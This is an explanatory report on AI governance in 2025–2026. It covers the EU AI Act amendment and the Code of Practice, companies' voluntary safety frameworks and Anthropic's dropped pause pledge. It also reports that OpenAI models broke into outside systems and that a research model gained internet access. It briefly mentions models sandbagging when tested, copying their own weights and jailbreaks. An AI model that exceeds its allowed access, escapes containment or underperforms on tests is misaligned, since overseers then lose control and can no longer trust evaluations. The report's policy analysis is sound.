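The grace period for machine-readable marking was a compromise. The Commission and the Council wanted six months, and the Parliament's committees wanted three. CCIA Europe, an industry association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for twelve. The agreed period was four months and ended on 2 December 2026. Generators that came onto the market on or after 2 August had to mark their output from the start.

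The amendment broadened the permission to test for bias using sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health records, and made it apply sooner. The Act originally gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems, and it would have started to apply with the rest of their duties. The permission is now in a new Article 4a, which already applies, so providers can test their systems before December 2027. It also covers deployers of high-risk systems and companies that provide or use any other AI system or model.

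The EU's data-protection authorities asked for strict limits on this extension. The Council restored the condition that the processing must be "strictly necessary", and the final text keeps it. A bank can now check its fraud detector for ethnic bias even though the detector is not high-risk, but Article 4a does not require it to do so.

Smaller firms get several forms of relief:

- The Commission will write a simplified form for technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept.
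- Small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies can meet parts of the quality-management duty in a simpler way. Previously only microenterprises could.
- "Small mid-caps", which have outgrown the definition of a medium-sized firm but employ fewer than 750 people, can use the simplified form and face lower maximum fines.

A mid-cap company with a turnover of €100 million now faces a fine of at most €3 million for breaking the high-risk duties, down from €15 million. The reduction does not apply to fines for banned practices.

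The amendment also lightens all companies' duty on AI literacy, meaning their staff's understanding of AI. Companies must take measures to support it but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level. The Commission had proposed removing the duty from companies and estimated that this would save them €222.75 million, more than half of the €429.5 million a year that it said the whole proposal could save. Because the final law keeps a version of the duty, the actual saving is probably smaller.

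The total also includes €204 million in savings from the postponement, which end when the duties begin. That figure is the top of a range that starts at €68 million.

### More work for the AI Office

The AI Office is now solely responsible for two groups of AI systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, such as a chatbot whose maker also trained the model behind it. The second is AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. National authorities remain responsible for some systems in the first group: AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure, AI for listed uses in the administration of justice, and certain systems that police forces, border agencies or financial institutions provide themselves.

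For the systems it supervises, the Office can open investigations, enter business premises, copy records and question staff. It can fine a company or accept binding promises from it. A company that obstructs an investigation can face a further penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it continues to obstruct. National authorities that suspect one of these companies can refer the case to the Office, which has four months to tell them whether it will act.

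A single supervisor should reduce the risk that 27 countries judge the same chatbot differently. It may also need fewer people. The Commission estimated that the proposed role would take 53 extra full-time staff at the AI Office, 15 of them moved from other work, compared with 117 if member states kept the task, according to a Council of the European Union document. The final law requires the Office to have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the annual budget, so the Office could still lack the resources to use its powers fully.

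### Late standards and late authorities

In its proposal, the European Commission said the delay was needed because standards and guidance were missing and member states were late in setting up national authorities. European Union lawmakers repeated this explanation in the final text and added that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much.

The standards come from JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. Its December 2025 draft on risk management gives companies no legal protection until it goes through public enquiry and final approval and the Commission publishes a reference to it. In February, the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE wrote in *AI omnibus* (2026) that the standards would not be ready in time. Five months later, lawmakers still described them as delayed.

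A law may have reason to wait for standards, even though following them is voluntary, because some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. When the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it also follows standards covering all the AI requirements, or substitute specifications from the Commission. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the product, and a national authority must first designate that body.

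Many countries had no such authority. Hanane Taidi, head of TIC Council, an association of testing companies, told Euronews (2025) that "the system cannot fully function" until the national structures were in place. The amendment eases this problem by letting bodies that already test products under other EU laws assess the AI in those products, if the bodies meet certain conditions. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

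The number of countries that are ready depends on what is counted. The eight contact points that Marcelin reported in March 2026 come from a list on the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page. Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain had not yet confirmed theirs. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a website on the Act, counted authorities in national law instead. It found that, as of 17 June 2026, nine countries had named both the authorities the Act requires, one to supervise the market and one to designate testing bodies. Another 12, including Germany and France, had draft laws, announcements or only one authority in place. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had appointed neither.

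Four of those nine countries (Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta) were missing from the Commission's list, so the list understated progress somewhat. Even counting all nine, only a third of member states were ready ten months after the deadline.

Later reports are harder to interpret. *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), an article in the Danish newspaper B.T., stated in August that Denmark had not yet named a supervisor, although a Danish law had designated three authorities a year earlier. The two accounts may concern different parts of the Act. In September, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) mapped 72 bodies with duties under the Act in the 27 member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The map includes the expected regulators of Austria and Belgium, which had not been formally appointed as of June, so it is a safer guide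 to who will enforce the Act than to who can do so now.

A country can also appoint an authority without giving it enough staff. *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports capacity constraints and differing national structures. The postponement gives governments more time to prepare for the high-risk rules, but the bans and disclosure duties already apply. If a country has no authority, nobody at national level can enforce those bans and duties under the Act. The Commission can start legal proceedings against governments that miss the deadline.

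### Preparation time or a concession to industry

Few people disputed that the standards were late. The debate was about whether this justified delaying the high-risk rules, and whether the Commission had used the late standards as an excuse to weaken the Act.

Business groups said companies could not comply with requirements whose details did not yet exist. Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecoms operators, wanted the high-risk duties to start a full year after the standards were ready. Support for the delay went beyond industry. The European Economic and Social Committee, an official body in which employers, trade unions and civil society groups advise the EU, backed linking the duties to the standards. Daniel Schnurr of the think tank CERRE also thought the longer timeline was reasonable.

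Opponents saw the amendment as a retreat from rights the EU had recently granted. Non-governmental organisations and members of the public told the Commission that the timeline did not need revising. The consumer organisation BEUC argued that the changes went far beyond targeted corrections. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, blamed the influence of Big Tech and called the package "an unprecedented attack on digital rights".

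The critics' best evidence is the parts of the proposal that late standards cannot explain. The Commission proposed ending companies' duty to train their staff, which they can do without a technical standard. It also proposed that providers no longer have to register systems they had themselves exempted from the high-risk rules, which would have made those exemptions harder for outsiders to find.

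The Commission's process gave critics another argument. The European Union briefing notes that the Commission's consultations were quite brief and that it did no separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. The Commission's own guidelines call for an assessment when a proposal has major effects or involves a choice between policies, and the start date was clearly a choice. The Commission estimated what companies would save, but without an impact assessment, lawmakers had no comparable estimate of the harm that job applicants or benefit claimants might suffer during 16 more months without the new protections.

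The case that the EU gave in to the United States is weaker. The US government had criticised European technology rules throughout 2025, and CCIA Europe, whose members include large American companies, lobbied for the delay. But European telecoms operators and small firms also wanted more time, and the standards would have been late regardless of US pressure. That pressure may have made the Commission more willing to reopen the Act, but the timing alone is not enough to show that it did.

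The final text suggests that lobbying by both sides had some effect. Industry got the delay and special treatment for machinery, but not twelve months for marking or a start date that moved with the standards. Civil society groups failed to stop the delay but won back a shorter version of the registration duty, and companies kept some responsibility for AI literacy.

The fixed dates could revive the same dispute. If JTC 21 has not finished the standards by December 2027, the duties will start without them unless the EU amends the Act again. The Commission is already reviewing the combined effect of all its digital laws, and DIGITALEUROPE has described the postponement as a pause that should lead to "real simplification".

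## Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies

AI companies began making public safety promises to governments in 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. No authority can fine a company simply for breaking one of these promises, but legislators have borrowed from them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, company safety frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in the EU, California and New York.

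### The White House and Seoul promises

On 21 July 2023 seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments, which WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) describes. They promised to:

- test models before release by attacking them to find dangerous flaws, a practice known as red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and each other
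- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- make it easier for outsiders to find and report flaws
- develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images
- publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for
- give priority to research on harms such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as disease and climate change

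Outsiders can check some of these promises more easily than others. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report on its model, but it is hard to judge whether the company has done enough research on bias.

The commitments covered only models more powerful than the best ones of the time, as JD Supra's *Tech Giants Pledge Responsible AI* notes. President Biden said the companies would implement them "immediately", KSL's *Top AI developers commit to security testing, clear labeling of AI-generated content* reports. Some commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would do the auditing or hold the companies accountable, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press story. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

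The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 were more international and more specific. Sixteen companies signed them at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the UK. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, and China's Zhipu among the signatories. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds in it beyond which a risk would be intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below these thresholds, as Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reports.

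The companies set their own thresholds, so a company could keep this promise by choosing one that its models were unlikely to reach soon. Some missed the deadline. Twenty companies had signed by March 2025, but METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted 12 published frameworks that month in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. President Trump called the one-page text "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It makes four recommendations: internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a dedicated team to run them, an outside auditor to check them, and an independent board committee to oversee the team (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary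 White House AI safety accord*). The accord goes further than the 2023 commitments by recommending an outside auditor, but each company appoints its own. Deutscher also notes that the signatories had already adopted several of the recommended practices.

### How a company safety framework works

Biological and chemical weapons are a good example of how a framework operates, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for them.

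A company first names a dangerous capability and works out how it could lead to harm. For example, someone without specialist training could use a chatbot to make a known pathogen. The company then decides how much help from the model would be too much.

| Framework | Threshold for weapons | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
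| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | The model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group; the board can reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | The model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | An internal governance body |

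Anthropic's version was still listed as current on 2 December 2026. OpenAI's predates the rewrite it announced in August 2026.

Next, the company tests the model. Testers may ask it expert questions about laboratory work, or compare how well people plan a task using the model with how well they plan it using only the internet. A model that refuses to answer can look harmless even if it has the knowledge, so testers also try versions trained to refuse less and use prompting techniques that bring out the model's best performance.

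Terms such as "significantly" and "meaningful" leave a lot to the judgement of whoever reads the results. Anthropic dropped fixed tests from its policy in October 2024, arguing that they could miss new risks or be too cautious. Its staff now have to use all the evidence to argue that a model is safe enough. This is probably better science, but it makes it harder for an outsider to prove that a model has crossed the threshold.

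A model that reaches the threshold needs safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists several against weapons misuse, including classifiers, separate programs that scan conversations and block dangerous ones. Vetted users can get exemptions from the classifiers. The company also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, tricks that get past the safeguards, and protects the model's weights from theft.

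Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. Company experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate for the company to go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that can choose a majority of its directors.

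The frameworks also deal with exceptions. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets unclear rules, and only the board can change the policy, after consulting the Trust. The board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar dangers. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

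All of these people and bodies belong to the company or its governance structure. An outside expert can criticise a release but has no vote on it.

### Do companies keep their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) is the most detailed test of the 2023 commitments. It scores the 16 signatories against a rubric based on the eight commitments, using what the companies had disclosed about their own behaviour. The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, all scored at least 60%.

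Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The study used only public information, so its scores may understate what companies have done. A zero does not prove that a company's security is weak, because the company may have good reasons not to describe its defences. The researchers also had to decide for themselves what some vaguely worded promises required. Apple signed a year after the first seven companies, so it had less time to act.

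Wang and colleagues blame part of the problem on the commitments' design, since the White House created no way to monitor the companies or to tell the public what they had done. More than two years later, it was still highly uncertain what many of the companies had done to fulfil their promises.

The Future of Life Institute publishes a broader scorecard, the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, including their safety frameworks, their handling of current harms and their plans for controlling much more capable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including Meta and xAI, got a D or D-. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, and another panel might have graded differently.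 The Index also judges whether companies' practices are good enough, so a company could keep every promise and still get a poor grade.

Promises to a specific partner are easier to check than general pledges. At the UK's first AI safety summit, in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the British government test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not yet done this by late April 2024.

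Companies sometimes report their own lapses. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, which could have made the model look less capable than it was. Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal and extended the testing interval to six months. The disclosure was useful because outsiders would have had trouble discovering these lapses. But a company that can extend a deadline after missing it has less reason to meet the next one.

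### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels and required the company to have each level's safeguards in place before its models reached that level. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, the company had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

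Later versions made the system more flexible. On 14 May 2025, for example, Anthropic decided that its third level of security did not need to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It activated that level for the first time eight days later. Anthropic explained that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, not from a few employees with access to its weights. That argument is reasonable, but changing a standard just before it applies makes the company look as if it is fitting the standard to what it is ready to meet.

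On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but said that it was becoming harder to be confident of this and that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models this capable.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that version 3.0 dropped the pledge to pause. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic argues more fully in the policy that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer would lose its ability to do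 safety research at the frontier, and the world could become more dangerous as a result.

The argument has some merit, because a pause by one company doesn't stop the others. However, every leading developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all accept it, none will pause. Anthropic recognises this problem and recommends in its policy that third parties judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers.

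The current policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, the policy's term for models that can automate AI research to a dramatic extent.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It must then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
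- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It must then delay until it matches their level of protection.

Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. In that case, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Version 3.1, from April 2026, also clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

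In exchange for the weaker pledge, the public gets more information. The policy adds Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals against which Anthropic grades itself. One goal was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records this goal as completed on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The policy describes the roadmap's goals as public targets, not hard commitments.

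An outside review of a Risk Report is required only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and its public version leaves out important information. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. For example, if more computing power and better methods normally make training nine times more effective in a year, they would have to make it about 81 times more effective (9 × 9) in the same time.

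In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second test is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if that progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, not steady progress. But the company could come to depend on AI for most of its research progress without meeting this test, and so without triggering a compulsory outside review.

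Later in the year, Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January 2027, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. More than 100 staff moved to safety work. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial".

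Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes Anthropic's steps as voluntary and unilateral. He considers halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants it to go slowly enough to be safe and asks for legislation that includes speed limits. Anthropic's delay in releasing its next model is evidence that a company can hold back without a binding pledge. The delay also seems to have done it little harm with investors, since its shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. A longer delay while rivals released better models would be a harder test of voluntary restraint.

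### OpenAI's pauses and new rules

OpenAI stopped work twice in 2026, after its models had broken into outside computer systems that summer. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It also planned to rewrite its safety rules, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026).

The second pause was broader. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes OpenAI had made by November. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and OpenAI uses its strongest models to search continually for ways out of the containment. If someone orders a halt, a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds.

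OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model now needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The earlier review matters because a model can do damage inside a company, or escape from it, before any customer uses it. The EU's product-safety approach is less suited to that risk because it mainly checks systems before sale.

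These pauses are good evidence that self-regulation can interrupt expensive work. But both came after something had gone wrong, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began breaking into outside systems. If the report is right, the company had information that could have led it to act sooner.

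### Assessors inside the companies

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff from the evaluator METR had access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

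In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026): METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This improves on the 2023 commitments, which relied mostly on what companies chose to disclose. An assessor inside the company can examine unreleased models and check whether staff follow the safety framework in practice, neither of which Wang and colleagues could do.

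The comparison with bank examiners is limited because they work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot send them away. METR has no such power and can work at Anthropic only with the company's consent. Because few organisations are qualified, METR now also assesses two direct competitors. That gives it a useful basis for comparison, but if it misses a type of risk at one company, it may well miss it at the other.

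### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

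The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence does not settle which account is right. A company with powerful models has legitimate secrets, and sharing them carelessly could be dangerous. The researchers could also have broken a confidentiality rule while raising a valid concern. An outsider would need to know what they shared and what they had permission to share.

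The case still exposes a weakness in voluntary oversight, because outside assessors depend on staff to tell them where to look. In its policy, Anthropic promises to protect employees from retaliation if they report breaches of the policy, and to let them send complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member. These protections are also voluntary, and the policy gives employees no outside body to appeal to.

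## EU rules for the most capable models and the Code of Practice

Since 2 August 2025, EU law has required providers of the most advanced AI models to test them for dangerous capabilities. The AI Act places some duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model and adds more for models with systemic risk. The Act states most of these duties in a sentence or two, and the voluntary Code of Practice explains in much more detail how providers can meet them.

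### Two levels of duty

Article 53 covers all general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the online text as amended in 2026, each provider must:

- document how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and show this to the AI Office or national authorities on request
- give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand what it can and cannot do
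- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which must cover how it detects and respects notices from rightsholders who have reserved their works
- publish a summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office

A software company that builds a hiring tool on another firm's model needs information about the model's limits, because it has to tell its own customers where the tool tends to fail.

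Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights and architecture, do not have to write the documentation for authorities or for other companies. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of those models. A provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay; and protect the model and the hardware that holds it against attack. The definition on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page limits systemic risk to dangers specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The danger must also significantly affect the EU market and be able to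 spread widely through the products built on the model.

New models have had to comply since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce the rules only from 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

### Estimating a model's training compute

The threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which the law presumes systemic risk, is in the European Commission's *Article 51*. Engineers often estimate a model's training compute with a simple formula:

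training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are short pieces of text, often parts of words. During training, the computer does about six operations per parameter for each token. It uses about two, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four to work out how the parameters should change.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10^25 FLOP? |
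|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 200 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |

The 70-billion-parameter model would cross the threshold if its provider trained it on about 24 trillion tokens. The formula gives only a rough estimate, and the Act counts all the computation used for training, so a provider near the threshold needs to keep proper records of that computation.

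A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Either can happen before training ends. Recital 112 of the Act, in the version published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, notes that companies plan training and allocate computing power in advance.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider can contest the result in the same notification by arguing that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The provider might show, for instance, that the model performs far below the leading ones despite the computation used to train it. If the Commission finds the evidence too weak, the extra duties apply.

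The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the criteria the Commission then considers, such as the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data. The provider can later ask for a reassessment, but according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.52*, it must give new, detailed and objective reasons.

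### Why compute is a contested measure

The Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the best current models, but its threshold of 10^25 FLOP is fixed. In July 2025 the threshold still covered every frontier model, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). As computing gets cheaper, it also covers models that are no longer near the frontier.

The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter raised this problem. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties. In a statement reprinted on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, create a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, and explore measures other than compute. As of 27 July 2026, the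 legal text still contained the original threshold.

A compute threshold can also miss capable models. Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only that fraction. A trillion-parameter model that uses 40 billion parameters per token would need about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. That is less than the 70-billion-parameter model in the table needs, though the larger model could well be more capable. Developers can also improve a model's answers by having it use more compute when it responds to a question, and none of that compute counts as training.

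Compute remains useful as a first filter. Capability tests are closer to what the law is meant to regulate, but they come later, and a weak test can make a model look safer than it is. According to the recital reprinted by Mishcon de Reya, legislators intended the compute figure as an initial threshold that the Commission would adjust and supplement with benchmarks. The main problem so far is that the Commission has not adjusted it.

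### How the Code came about

Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage codes of practice and may invite model providers and national authorities to help write them. Civil society groups, academics and other companies may support the work. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 56* page gives a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the first codes.

The Code for general-purpose models appeared on 10 July, about ten weeks late. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 participants, including AI companies, academics, rightsholders and civil society organisations, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). They had published three drafts since November 2024. Matthias Samwald, Marietje Schaake and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio chaired the work on the safety chapter, supported by six vice-chairs.

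The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final version has ten. The lower number alone does not show that the Code became weaker, because one commitment can contain many measures. The decision to leave out key performance indicators, which Article 56 calls for "as appropriate", is more telling. The drafters said in the third draft that they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. The AI Office therefore receives long written explanations, with few common figures for comparing companies' safety work.

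Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, correspond to Article 53 and are open to all providers of general-purpose models. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) summarises their main measures. A signatory fills in a standard documentation form, keeps each version for ten years and responds within 14 days to requests from companies that use the model. When it collects training data, it respects technical barriers and robots.txt, a file that lists which pages of a website automated visitors should not access. It also avoids known piracy sites and gives rightsholders a contact for complaints.

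The safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

### The safety chapter step by step

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) centres on a process that a company repeats for each major model. A developer preparing to release a model that is unusually good at biology, for example, would go through this process.

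The company first needs a safety framework, much like those some developers had already published voluntarily. It describes which risks the company considers acceptable, what safeguards each level of risk requires and who is responsible. It also estimates when the company will have a model that reaches a higher risk level than any of its existing ones. The company sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of the framework's approval. The company reviews the framework at least once a year and must list in the review any occasions on which it failed to follow its own rules.

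**Identifying risks.** Every signatory has to examine four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The company also looks for other systemic risks, such as risks to public mental health, democratic processes or critical infrastructure. It then writes scenarios describing how each risk could lead to harm. One scenario for the biology model might be that a person with little training uses it to plan how to produce a known pathogen.

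The company analyses each risk by gathering background evidence, testing the model and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate". The tests must draw out at least as much of the model's ability as the people in the misuse scenario could. If those people could retrain the model or connect it to laboratory software, testers should try that too. The company must also reduce the risk that the model deliberately performs badly because it has detected a test.

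**Deciding what is acceptable.** For each of the four compulsory risks, the company defines measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. In the example, a model at a middle tier might give beginners useful help, and one at the top tier might enable experts to design new pathogens. The company adds a safety margin to allow for errors in the tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. It can go ahead only if it judges each risk and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict, delay or withdraw the model as necessary, add protection and assess it again.

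**Safeguards** can include filtering the training data, blocking dangerous answers or giving access only to vetted users. They must withstand attempts to get around them. Companies must also protect the model from theft by, at a minimum, insiders and a criminal group of roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. This minimum does not include foreign governments, but companies must add any other attackers they expect. Insiders can include AI models themselves, so companies isolate a model to stop it from copying its own weights elsewhere. Models less capable than one anyone can download are exempt from the security commitment.

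A company should give the AI Office a model report by the day it releases a model. The report explains why the remaining risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. It includes all the relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge more than a summary score. It outlines how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. A company acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version straight away. Companies normally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

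The public sees much less, because companies publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercial secrets. Outside researchers may therefore have little evidence to challenge a company's conclusion.

**External evaluation.** Qualified independent outside evaluators must also test the model before release, with two exceptions. Under the Code, a testing period of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks. After release, the company must give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as at least similarly safe to an existing reference model. The company normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

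**Incident reports.** If the model has contributed to serious harm, or probably has, the company reports it to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. The deadline depends on the harm and runs from the day the company learns of its model's involvement.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
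| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

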